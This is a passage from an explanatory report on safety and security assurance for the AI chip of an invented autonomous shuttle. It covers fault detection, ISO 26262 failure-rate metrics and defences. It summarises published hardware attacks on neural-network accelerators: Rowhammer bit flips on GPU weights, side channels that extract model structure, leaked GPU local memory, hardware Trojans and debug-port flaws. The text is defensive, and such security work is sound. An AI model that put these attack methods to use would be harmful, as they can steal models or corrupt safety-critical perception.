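| Flip two bits in one memory word, using the maker's test feature | The island receives the ECC alarm and commands a stop |
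| Run enemy processes on all cores and accelerators | No stop, and test alarms still arrive on time |
| Stop the island itself | The separate brake controller notices the silence and brakes |

The team measures the time from each failure to the brake signal. In an invented result, an alarm takes 2 ms to reach the brake controller when the chip is idle and 35 ms when enemy processes are running, because the island reads its error records through the main interconnect. The longer delay exceeds the assumed 20 ms, so the team connects the alarm directly to the brake controller through one of the chip's pins.

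### Adding a second channel

A second channel outside the chip can detect errors that on-chip mechanisms miss. What it detects depends on how much it differs from the first:

| Arrangement | Random fault in one chip | Design bug in the chip | Mistake by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network on two identical chips | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Same network on two different chips | Yes | Usually | No |
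| Two networks on two different chips | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Network with a conventional monitor | If it makes the output visibly unsafe | If it makes the output visibly unsafe | If the monitor covers the situation |

Two different chips also disagree when there is no fault, because they round differently and some scores lie close to 0.5. The shuttle could wait to raise an alarm until the lists differ for three images in a row. The first affected result may arrive 150 ms after the fault and the third 100 ms later, so detection would take up to 250 ms, which is still within the limit.

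A disagreement between two channels does not show which one is wrong. The shuttle can stop when this happens, but a system that has to keep operating needs a third channel or some other way to decide which is right.

Two different networks could catch many more errors if their mistakes were independent. If each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same person only once in a million. Ashmore and Sharp note that machine learning may make such diversity cheaper, because computing time replaces some of the programmers' work. Whether the mistakes are independent is a separate question, which software engineers have studied since the 1980s.

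### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then processed the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared all 241 outputs for each case with those of a carefully tested reference program.

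Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

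Algirdas Avižienis, who advocated the method and helped write the standard definitions of fault and failure, objected along with several former students. They argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had not tested independence in their own experiments. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion as their experiment, and whose team included one of the critics. The NASA result is the stronger answer because that team had used a development method close to the one the critics recommended.

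Diversity still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote among three failed in 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, against about 115 expected. Voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of possible groups of three never failed. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas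 Knight and Leveson had not attributed theirs to the specification.

Neither experiment involved neural networks, but the shared failures probably arose because some inputs are hard for any system, and this applies to neural networks too. Two networks trained on similar pictures may both miss a person in dark clothing seen through a wet windscreen. If the people who labelled the pictures overlooked wheelchair users, both networks will learn from the same omission. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that combined systems are generally more reliable but see no feasible way to validate that the component systems fail independently.

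The shuttle's team can at least count how often two networks miss the same labelled pedestrian. Ashmore and Sharp suggest that large data sets may make this easier. The case for a second channel is much stronger for random hardware faults, provided the two chips do not share power, cooling or another vulnerable part.

### Why a good monitor is hard to define

A conventional monitor avoids the problem of similar training because it doesn't learn from pictures. For example, the shuttle's obstacle sensor could measure distances with a laser and apply the brakes if anything is too close. Ordinary software can do this, so the team can assure it by ordinary methods.

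Defining "too close" is difficult. At top speed the shuttle takes about two seconds to stop once it commands the brakes. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 3 m. To be certain of stopping for everyone who might step out, the monitor would have to watch a strip extending 3 m on either side of the shuttle. On a campus road this strip includes the pavement, so the shuttle would brake for people waiting at a bus stop. If the team narrows the strip, the monitor misses someone who steps out quickly.

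A more sophisticated monitor could predict where each person is going, but it would then have to recognise people, which the team doubted the network could do reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby see a choice between monitors that engineers can assure but whose interventions may be unacceptably crude, and AI monitors that behave acceptably but nobody can fully assure. One way to avoid this choice is to change the task, for example by giving the shuttle a dedicated track.

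Another approach is to use several layers of protection, as nuclear power stations do. An AI channel dedicated to safety could handle most dangerous situations early and gently, leaving a simple monitor as a last resort. The channel needs its own perception, and preferably its own sensors, because if it relied on the main network's list of objects, it could not react to a pedestrian missing from that list.

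The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows why the monitor should not depend on classifying objects. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, and never established her path. A monitor that checked only for something solid ahead would not have had that problem, although it might also have braked for a drifting plastic bag.

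### When stopping is not safe

An aircraft needs another way to keep flying after one of its systems detects an error. Knight and Leveson describe the wing flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing. A Swedish railway system with two programs turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed, because trains can stop and wait.

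Where no such backup exists, the remaining channels have to take over the function, and the developer needs evidence both that they will detect the failure and that they can perform the function. Switching over also takes time. If a car loses its steering computer on a motorway, the replacement may need to be running already, because the car could leave its lane before a newly started program is ready.

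Even a slow shuttle can stop in the wrong place. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and the invented shuttle might stop across the hospital's ambulance entrance. Its designers could allow it to move clear at 3 km/h using only the obstacle sensor and the separate microcontroller, without relying on the faulty chip. At that speed it stops within 0.3 m in about half a second, during which a pedestrian walks only 0.7 m, so the simple monitor has to cover a much narrower strip.

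## Calculating whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable

The shuttle's checks catch most hardware faults but not all, so the team has to work out whether the faults they miss are rare enough for ASIL C. ISO 26262 has three measures for this, all calculated from failure rates in FIT. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation.

### Three measures and their targets

ISO (2018) defines the measures in relation to a safety goal, which for the invented shuttle is to brake for any pedestrian in its way. Engineers sort the faults of every part that matters to the goal into four groups:

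- A **single-point fault** breaks the safety goal by itself, in a part that has no safety mechanism.
- A **residual fault** also breaks the goal by itself, in a part whose safety mechanism misses it.
- A **multiple-point fault** does harm only in combination with another fault. A flipped bit that error-correcting memory repairs belongs here, and so does a defect in the repair circuit. If nobody notices the defect, it is **latent**.
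- A **safe fault** does not noticeably raise the chance of breaking the goal.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal by themselves. The latent fault metric (LFM) is the share of the failure rate from those faults that does not stay hidden. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per hour, over the operating life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

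- SPFM = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate
- LFM = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)
- PMHF ≈ single-point rate + residual rate + rate of harmful pairs of faults

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

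There are no targets for ASIL A. All three targets are recommendations at ASIL B, and the target for the latent-fault metric is still a recommendation at ASIL C. A team may also take its targets from a similar design with a good record.

### The shuttle's chip

The residual rate of a part is its failure rate multiplied by the share of faults that its safety mechanisms miss. With invented rates, the shuttle's SoC looks like this:

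| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Residual rate (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 400 | 99.9% | 0.4 |
| Compute array | 80 | 90% | 8.0 |
| Control logic | 20 | 99% | 0.2 |
| Total | 500 | | 8.6 |

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is 1 − 8.6/500 = 98.3%, which meets the target for ASIL C but not for ASIL D. If latent faults account for another 30 FIT, the latent-fault metric (LFM) is 1 − 30/491.4 = 93.9%, which meets both targets for that metric.

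The SPFM is as high as 98.3% largely because the memories account for four fifths of the chip's failure rate and are very well protected. Without them, it would be 91.8%. Doubling the memory would raise the residual rate slightly, to 9.0 FIT, but would also raise the SPFM to 99.0%, which meets the ASIL D target. ISO warns that parts with high failure rates can dominate the metric in this way, and suggests a separate target for each kind of hardware. The shuttle's team should therefore ask the maker for figures for the compute array alone.

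A chip can also have a low PMHF but miss the SPFM targets. Texas Instruments (2021) reports a PMHF of 3.67 FIT for the TCAN1167-Q1, a small chip for car networks, but an SPFM of 80.75%, below even the ASIL B target. A buyer may still be able to use such a chip, because the targets apply to the complete function and checks outside the chip can catch some of its faults.

### The budget for the whole function

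The 100 FIT limit covers everything from the camera to the brakes, so the SoC can use only part of it. The SoC's residual faults account for 8.6 FIT, and pairs of faults add little. If the shuttle runs for 3,000 hours a year for ten years, a latent fault that appears at a random time remains for 15,000 hours on average. At a latent fault rate of 30 FIT, the chance that one is present at any given moment therefore averages 30 × 10⁻⁹ × 15,000 = 0.00045. Even if any other fault in the chip would then break the safety goal, the chip's total fault rate is 500 FIT, so such pairs would add only 0.00045 × 500, or about 0.2 FIT. That leaves about 91 FIT for the camera, its link, the power supply and the brake controller.

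Published budgets differ in how much they leave for other parts. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 of the 10 FIT available at ASIL D, leaving 7 for other hardware. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) allots all 10 FIT to the SoC, leaving none for the sensors or the brakes. It divides the 10 FIT by area, which gives the accelerator a strict budget of between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT, depending on its size.

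For the operator's 40 shuttles, 100 FIT would mean one dangerous failure in about 83 years. The team should not present that as a forecast, because ISO states that the target values have no absolute significance and are useful mainly for comparing a new design with existing ones. ISO even lets a developer assign the full target to each of up to ten systems when any one of them could violate the same safety goal.

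### Removing the watchdog

Suppose the 99% coverage of the control logic depends on a watchdog outside the chip, which the maker's safety manual lists as an assumption of use. To save a part, the shuttle's designers use the same chip's internal watchdog instead, and coverage falls to 60%. The control logic's residual rate rises from 0.2 to 20 × 40% = 8 FIT. This brings the total to 16.4 FIT and the SPFM to 96.7%, just below the ASIL C target.

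The other two measures would not reveal the problem, because the LFM hardly changes and 16.4 FIT is still far below 100. A team that copied the maker's 98.3% into its assurance case would also miss it. The Novosense engineers in 董's article cite this swap when they warn against treating a chip's metrics as conclusions about the system. They also mention projects that switch off program-flow monitoring, which checks that a program's steps run in the right order.

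Restoring the watchdog is a better remedy than raising the coverage of the compute array from 90% to 92%. The higher coverage would bring the SPFM back to 97.0%, but 40% of the control-logic faults would still go undetected. At ASIL C and D, ISO requires a separate argument for any part with coverage below 90%, but a team may treat a whole SoC as one part. The overall coverage of this SoC would be 97%, so the control logic might not get a separate argument.

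Even the original 99% needs evidence, because a simple watchdog would miss most of the harmful controller faults that Tedeschi and colleagues simulated.

### One cause that disables both channels

A second channel makes dangerous failures very rare if the two channels fail independently. Suppose an ASIL D system has two channels of 500 FIT each, and a check after every hour of driving finds any failed channel. With independent failures, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is (5 × 10⁻⁷)² = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.00025 FIT.

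Suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both channels at once, such as a voltage dip in a shared power supply. Two per cent of 500 FIT is 10 FIT, which equals the entire ASIL D target and is 40,000 times the rate of independent double failures. Neither adding a third channel on the same supply nor checking every minute instead of every hour would reduce this rate. Cutting the shared portion to 0.5%, for example with separate supplies, would reduce it to 2.5 FIT.

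The 2% is an assumption, and a team can rarely measure such a figure because there are so few shared failures. ISO's formulas for sorting failure rates hold only if all failures are independent, so engineers have to add shared causes to the analysis. They can start from a list of shared parts like the one the team made for the safety island. The semiconductor part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has a chapter and worked examples on this analysis.

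Not every shared failure is dangerous. If the shuttle's brakes apply themselves when they lose power, a complete power cut stops the vehicle. A brief dip in power that corrupts both channels but leaves the brakes powered is more dangerous, because the brakes don't apply automatically.

### Where the failure rates come from

The calculation is less precise than it looks, because the failure rates in its first column are often little more than educated guesses. ISO accepts rates from industry handbooks, field returns or expert judgement. Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380* explains that field data is scarce because a new chip has no history and many makers do not get all the failed chips back from their customers.

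Makers therefore tend to take failure rates from handbooks. With SN 29500, a Siemens standard, an engineer looks up a reference rate by type of chip and number of transistors, then adjusts it for temperature, voltage and use. For one simple amplifier, the reference rate is 12 FIT at 55 °C. IEC TR 62380 instead adds together separate rates for the silicon, the package and electrical overstress. IEC published it in 2004 and has since withdrawn it, but its equations are still in ISO 26262's part on semiconductors. Applying them to an AI chip with billions of transistors is a large extrapolation.

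The two handbooks also cover different things. SN 29500 has no allowance for solder joints, which makes its estimates optimistic. In Texas Instruments' figures for the TCAN1167-Q1, the package accounts for 9.98 of the chip's 19.31 FIT, more than the silicon, but the invented table for the shuttle's SoC covers only the silicon.

A chip's failure rate also depends on how it is used. Texas Instruments (2022) calculated the metrics of another network chip, the TLIN1431-Q1, for the neutron flux at sea level in New York and the standard profile of a car's passenger compartment. In that profile, the electronics run for about 500 hours a year, a sixth of the shuttle's 3,000. The shuttle's team needs the maker to repeat the calculation for the shuttle's operating hours, temperatures and altitude.

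Handbook rates also describe only the middle of a chip's life, when failures are fairly rare and steady. Rajaram notes that the standards do not support calculations with a changing rate, so engineers use a constant rate meant to be pessimistic. A constant rate fits poorly with the defects that appear late in data centres. ByteDance's incidents imply a rate of about 510 FIT for silent corruption alone, slightly more than the invented rate for all faults in the shuttle's SoC. Data-centre GPUs are larger, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to trust the handbook to within a factor of two.

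The effect of an error in the failure rates depends on which rates are wrong. If every rate in the shuttle's table were twice as high, the SPFM would stay at 98.3%, but the residual rate would double to 17.2 FIT. If only the compute array's rate were three times as high, the SPFM would fall to 96.3%, below the ASIL C target.

When a team lacks good evidence for a part's failure rate, ISO lets it rely on added safety mechanisms, provided their coverage of that part reaches the SPFM target for the whole function. The shuttle's compute array would then need 97% coverage instead of 90%. This rule is sensible for AI accelerators, because a team can test coverage by injecting faults but may wait years for a reliable failure rate.

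### Failures that count as zero

All three measures cover only random hardware failures. A design bug that made the multipliers in all 40 shuttles give the same wrong answer would add nothing to the total, and neither would a wrong cache setting or the power-saving mode that delayed the brakes. Rajaram adds that the calculation excludes bit flips from electromagnetic interference, which count as systematic faults because good design can prevent them.

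The figures also exclude cases where the hardware works but the network fails to recognise a pedestrian. Andreasyan and colleagues assign such failures to ISO 21448 and attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. An attacker who alters the weights does not act at a random rate, so no FIT figure would describe the risk.

A chip can therefore meet every target and still be unsafe. The calculation supports only one part of the shuttle's claim about detecting errors, that undetected random faults are rare enough. The tests of timing, configuration and matching results have to support the other parts.

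### Whether faults that the network tolerates are safe

The shuttle's table treats every undetected fault as dangerous, although most of the faults in the injection experiments left the network's answer unchanged. If the team counted half of the faults in the compute array and control logic as safe on this basis, and coverage of the other half stayed the same, the residual rate would fall from 8.6 to 4.5 FIT. The SPFM would rise to 99.1%, enough for ASIL D, with no change to the hardware.

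There is good evidence for giving some credit. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped single bits in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Flips in weights spoiled 1.8% of previously correct classifications, and flips in intermediate results spoiled 1.3%. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, where flips do the most damage.

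Tan and colleagues give the example of a fault in an auxiliary counter that reaches a module's output but hardly affects the main control loop. If engineers class this fault as unsafe, they have to protect the counter as heavily as a critical circuit. In an accelerator, unnecessary duplication takes up chip area and time that the designers could use for a better network.

The main objection is that fault tolerance depends as much on the network and its training as on the chip. In simulations reported in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), replacing a simple network with LeNet, another small network, made critical faults a tenth as likely on the same task of reading handwritten digits. Training LeNet on a harder set of images then made them more than ten times as likely. A chip maker cannot promise a tolerance that varies so much between customers,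 and the shuttle's team would have to measure it again after every retraining.

An average over many images can also mislead, because a damaged weight affects every image until something reloads it. Geissler and colleagues' 1.8% could mean that a few faults ruin most images and most faults are safe, or that almost every fault ruins a few images and hardly any are safe. They traced nearly all the errors from damaged weights to the highest exponent bit, which suggests the first explanation for ResNet-50. The shuttle's 8-bit weights have no exponent, so the team cannot assume the same for them.

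Credit for tolerance may also overlap with credit for other protection. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that error-correcting memory removed tolerable errors more effectively than critical ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 errors are critical without this memory, and that adding it leaves 15 errors, 10 of them critical. A team that applied the original 20% to those 15 errors would expect three critical errors instead of ten.

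The case for claiming credit is weaker for permanent faults. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) reports that even very low rates of permanent faults sharply reduced the accuracy of an accelerator modelled on Google's TPU. The design could work with half its units faulty, but only after engineers located and bypassed the faults and, for the best results, retrained the network for that individual chip.

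According to Rajaram, ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to lower the base rate of radiation-induced errors just because some of them will have no visible effect. Engineers can still enter a share of safe faults as a separate term in the calculation, where an assessor can see and question it. That share may be an assumed round figure instead of a measurement. Texas Instruments treats no permanent faults as safe by default in one of its chip analyses, but in its analysis of the TLIN1431-Q1 it treats half of the permanent faults in the digital logic, read-only memory and package as safe.

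The shuttle's team could reasonably claim credit for brief faults in values that the chip recalculates for every image, using a share measured on the exact software release. It should not claim credit for permanent faults or damaged weights, and it should report the metrics with and without the credit. The shuttle meets the ASIL C target without the credit, at 98.3%.

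## Protecting information and preventing tampering

The failure-rate calculation leaves out attackers, who can pick the most damaging bit to change, wait for the busiest hour, and repeat a successful attack on all 40 shuttles. The fourth claim in the shuttle's assurance argument is that no unauthorised person can alter the software, weights or settings, or copy the weights or stored images. To support it, the team lists what the chip holds, works out how someone could reach it, and looks for evidence that the defences work.

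### Which losses endanger people

| On the chip | Loss that can endanger people | Loss that mainly harms secrecy or business |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone alters them and the network misses pedestrians | A competitor copies them |
| Camera images | Someone replaces them with old or false ones | Someone copies pictures of patients and passers-by |
| Keys | Someone copies a key that lets them install altered software | Someone copies a key that only unlocks stored images |
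| Firmware | Someone alters it | Someone copies it |
| Settings | Someone lowers the clock speed or gives away the network's cache | Someone reads them |

In most rows, only alteration endangers people. Keys are the exception, because someone who copies the right key can then alter everything else. The key that approves new software should therefore never be stored on a shuttle. Copied weights can also cause harm indirectly, because an attacker can use them to search, without time pressure, for a clothing pattern that stops the network from detecting a pedestrian.

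### Circuits altered in the supply chain

A hardware Trojan can stay inactive until a rare event triggers it, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan designed a Trojan called A2 and had it built into a working processor. The Trojan could be as small as a single logic gate, and it gave an ordinary program full control of the processor. It stayed inactive while the researchers ran a range of standard test programs.

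Inspection can find such changes if the inspector knows what the chip should look like. In 2023, a team in Bochum, Germany, compared microscope pictures of four chips with altered versions of their design files and found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest structures. The shuttle's team does not have the design files for its chip, and a modern SoC has much smaller structures than those four chips. Both research teams planted the changes themselves, so their results show what is possible, not how common Trojans are in chips on sale.

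According to Ashmore and Sharp, complete control of the supply chain would in theory be enough to keep Trojans out, but the chain is too large and changes too often. The team can still buy from authorised distributors, record which production batch each chip came from, and investigate any chip that behaves differently from the rest. For the remaining risk, Ashmore and Sharp propose a layered argument:

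- **Availability:** if a Trojan disables the SoC, the shuttle responds as it would to a hardware failure.
- **Integrity:** if a Trojan corrupts the results, checks on the output catch them. Where the output is hard to check, the design of the whole system has to prevent an undetected wrong result from causing harm.
- **Confidentiality:** the designers treat the SoC as an untrusted black box and rely on the rest of the system to keep information from escaping.

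### Where the layered argument fails

Hardware failures usually stop one shuttle at a time, but a Trojan triggered by a date could stop all 40 at once, including one across the ambulance entrance. Braking to a stop protects a pedestrian in front of the shuttle, but blocking the entrance could harm a patient in an ambulance. The emergency mode, which lets a shuttle move out of the way at 3 km/h, helps because it does not use the SoC.

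Output checks fail if the Trojan can also tamper with them. A monitor on the SoC's safety island does not protect against someone who altered the SoC, because they could have altered the monitor too. A second chip of the same type may contain the same Trojan. The 2,000 stored test images would not expose a Trojan that reacts only to a particular symbol in the picture. The separate obstacle sensor is a better check if its microcontroller comes from another maker, but it can still miss someone who steps out quickly from the side.

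The black-box approach works least well. The team can keep the software-signing key away from the SoC, but the accelerator needs usable weights and images to calculate. Encrypting the external memory stops a thief from reading the data on the memory chips, but the SoC still has to decrypt it.

The team can restrict where the data goes by passing all outgoing messages through a separate microcontroller. Suppose the network has 10 MB of weights and the SoC may send only one short status message a second. A Trojan that hid one byte in each message would need about 2,800 hours to send all the weights, which is almost a year of service. But the remote operator also needs video. If the video link carries 2 million bits a second and the Trojan can hide data in 1% of them, it could send all the weights in 67 minutes. With a video link, the restriction is therefore only weak evidence that the weights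 are protected, though it is strong evidence for a shuttle without one.

### Debug ports and start-up modes

Engineers use debug ports to stop a processor and to read or change its memory. Ashmore and Sharp point out that makers may develop these ports less rigorously because nobody is meant to use them in service. The ports also expose low-level information that should stay hidden.

A flaw in NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin and IGX Orin shows how serious an unprotected way into a chip can be. The flaw involved an untrusted start-up mode, and its effect was similar to that of an unprotected debug port. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, an attacker could run code on the device, alter its data and disclose information. The attacker needed physical access but no password or existing account. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in Jetson Linux 36.4.3 and IGX 1.1. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update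 Advisory* lists another flaw, improper authentication (checking of identity) in the start-up firmware of Jetson Orin modules.

Physical access is a realistic threat for shuttles that spend every night in a depot. The shuttle's configuration record requires locked debug ports, and the software checks that they are locked at start-up, but that would not stop someone who connects a cable later. A stronger defence is to lock the ports permanently by blowing fuses, which are tiny links in the chip that cannot be restored.

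If a chip starts to give wrong answers, its maker may need the debug port to find out why, but a permanently locked port cannot be used. Some chips therefore allow an authorised engineer to unlock one specific unit with a signed certificate. With such a chip, the team would have to test that the certificate for one shuttle does not unlock another, and that no shuttle can drive while its port is open.

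### Data left in shared memory

Programs that take turns on a GPU may share a small, fast memory inside it. If nothing clears this memory between turns, one program can read what another left behind. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed this on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, they recovered about 181 MB of data for each question another user asked a language model, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

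The attacker only needed to run an ordinary GPU program on the same machine. On the invented shuttle, that program could be an app for the passenger displays, and the leftover data could be pictures of people outside. As with stolen weights, none of the safety monitors would detect this.

Some of the makers have issued fixes, and NVIDIA and Arm told Sorensen and Khlaaf that their GPUs were not affected. Where no fix exists, each GPU program can overwrite the memory with zeros before it finishes. The compiler may delete the instructions that write the zeros, because nothing uses them afterwards. To verify that the instructions are still there, the team would have to examine the compiled program, and few tools exist for doing that on a GPU. Keeping other programs off the network's GPU, as the team already does for timing reasons, avoids most of the problem.

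### Signals that reveal the model

A chip's power use and electromagnetic signals vary with the calculation it is doing. Measuring them to learn secrets is a side-channel attack. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured the signals from a Google Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, and used them to identify the type, size and other settings of each layer in the neural networks running on it. Their accuracy was 99.91% in tests that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

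The attack did not recover the weights, so it did not produce a copy of the model. The attacker also needed to have the device in hand, with its fan and heat sink removed, and to be able to run other networks on it. Kurian and colleagues list another attack that did recover weights, from the Neural Compute Stick 2, through data that lingers in memory after a power cut. The camera images may also be at risk, because Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, present an attack that recovers the input data from an Edge TPU.

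The simplest defence is a sealed housing that shows if someone has tampered with it. Start-up checks that reject unapproved software also make it harder to run other networks for comparison. Neither measure stops an attacker who steals a whole shuttle and has plenty of time.

Chip designers can also use masking, which splits each secret number into random parts. For example, a chip could store a weight of 50 as 173 and 133, which add up to 306, or 50 in arithmetic that wraps round at 256. It chooses a new pair each time, so a signal that depends on only one part reveals nothing about the weight. But the chip has to do each multiplication at least twice, which would raise the accelerator's share of the shuttle's processing time from 30 ms to about 60 ms and exceed the 50 ms limit. Buyers of a closed accelerator usually can't add masking. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting side-channel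 protection to Edge TPUs.

The shuttle team could reasonably accept some risk of model theft, since the main loss is commercial, but it should not accept the same risk for a key that unlocks every shuttle. Each vehicle needs its own keys, so that taking one vehicle apart does not expose the other 39.

### Bits flipped on purpose

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program exploits this to flip bits in data it has no permission to change.

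In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They flipped only eight bits, but in the worst of 50 attempts, a single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80% to less than 0.1%. They tried four of the flips on five networks. The two that hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight did serious damage, while the other two lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and error-correcting code (ECC) was off.

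The shuttle's 8-bit integer weights have no exponent, so flipping one bit would usually do less harm than in a floating-point weight. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can target data other than the weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that flipping bits in the tables that control access to GPU memory could give an attacker control of the whole system, again with ECC off.

Switching ECC on no longer seems to be enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced thousands of times as many flips as before on the same model of card. With ECC on, they caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error put the GPU out of action until a reset or reboot. They also gained full control of the host computer. Three flips in the same piece of data can make this type of ECC "repair" it to a wrong value without raising an alarm.

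The result matters for the shuttle's failure-rate table, in which ECC and other mechanisms cover 99.9% of memory faults. That figure is based on the assumption that faults are random, and random faults seldom flip three bits close together. It doesn't measure what share of an attacker's bit flips the mechanisms would catch.

It is uncertain how far the attack applies to a vehicle. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. SoCs like the shuttle's generally use LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, but the GPUHammer paper cites an earlier attack on LPDDR too. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's 2025 advice to switch on ECC also covered its embedded Jetson products.

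NVIDIA's newer advice is to combine ECC with memory isolation, keep untrusted programs apart and monitor memory errors, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack in progress. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so the shuttle should react to the first unusual increase instead of waiting for a large total.

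The team can also check the weights while the shuttle is moving. Kučerák and colleagues showed with magnetic pulses that checking them when the network loads is not enough. If a processor core can compute fingerprints at 500 MB a second, checking all 10 MB of weights takes 20 ms. Spreading the check over five images would take 4 ms per image and complete a pass in 250 ms, just within the 290 ms available for detection. The check would use almost half of the 9 ms timing margin if it ran on the same core as the pedestrian program, so the team should run it on another core and repeat the timing tests.

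### Memory isolation and its limits

An SoC has circuits that control which parts of memory each program may use. A separate unit, the IOMMU, does the same for accelerators and other devices that read and write memory directly. On the shuttle, the IOMMU could let the video encoder read camera images and write compressed video, but block its access to the neural network's weights.

An IOMMU makes the GPUThor attack much harder but does not rule it out. According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to control of the host. Lin and colleagues gained control with the IOMMU on, but only by using a silent error, and they found only one. The 26 usable errors that ECC detected but could not correct gave them control only with the IOMMU off.

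Isolation can also fail because of a mistake in the chip or its firmware. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes a critical flaw in NVIDIA's DGX Spark that let privileged users reach protected areas of the SoC. The shuttle's team should therefore test this isolation from the inside. For example, it can give the passenger-display program the highest privileges an attacker might obtain, have it try to read the weights and change the memory-bandwidth limits, and check that every attempt fails.

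Circuit blocks that the chip's maker bought from other companies also need barriers. The team can ask which of these blocks the maker has wrapped in logic that restricts them, and which settings control that logic.

### What an accelerator's design can reveal

When a chip's design is open, engineers can look for missing barriers before manufacture. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has published. The paper focuses on the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator, including the parts that read and write memory.

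Their automated workflow used language models to list what needed protection, identify a possible weakness and write the tests. The weakness was that a request contains an address, data and two control bits, but nothing to show who sent it, so the module cannot tell whether the sender is authorised. In simulation, the researchers sent 31 requests, and the module forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator without checking privileges. The other used an address that belongs to no working part.

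The 30 results amount to one finding. Eight were rapid repeats of the same kind of request, and because the module has no check, a thousand more valid requests would presumably have gone through too. The simulation is still useful because it confirms that the behaviour suggested by the design occurs, which matters when a language model has proposed the weakness.

Hasan and colleagues do not claim that every chip with NVDLA is vulnerable. A chip designer may have put the barrier in front of the module, so that only trusted software can send requests to the module. Hasan and colleagues suggest three remedies: control access before requests reach the module, add the sender's identity to each request, or have the module accept a request only after an authorisation check.

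Based on the study, the buyer of a closed chip can ask the maker which programs can change the accelerator's settings and which circuit stops other programs from doing so. A certificate for the accelerator alone would not be enough to answer this, because that circuit may be elsewhere on the chip.

### Secure start-up and signed firmware

All these barriers depend on software that configures them correctly, so the shuttle has to know that the software is genuine. A digital signature provides evidence of this. The developer computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a private key, which stays in a secure place. The chip uses the matching public key to check the signature, but nobody can use the public key to make a new one. Start-up then works as a chain:

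1. The chip runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
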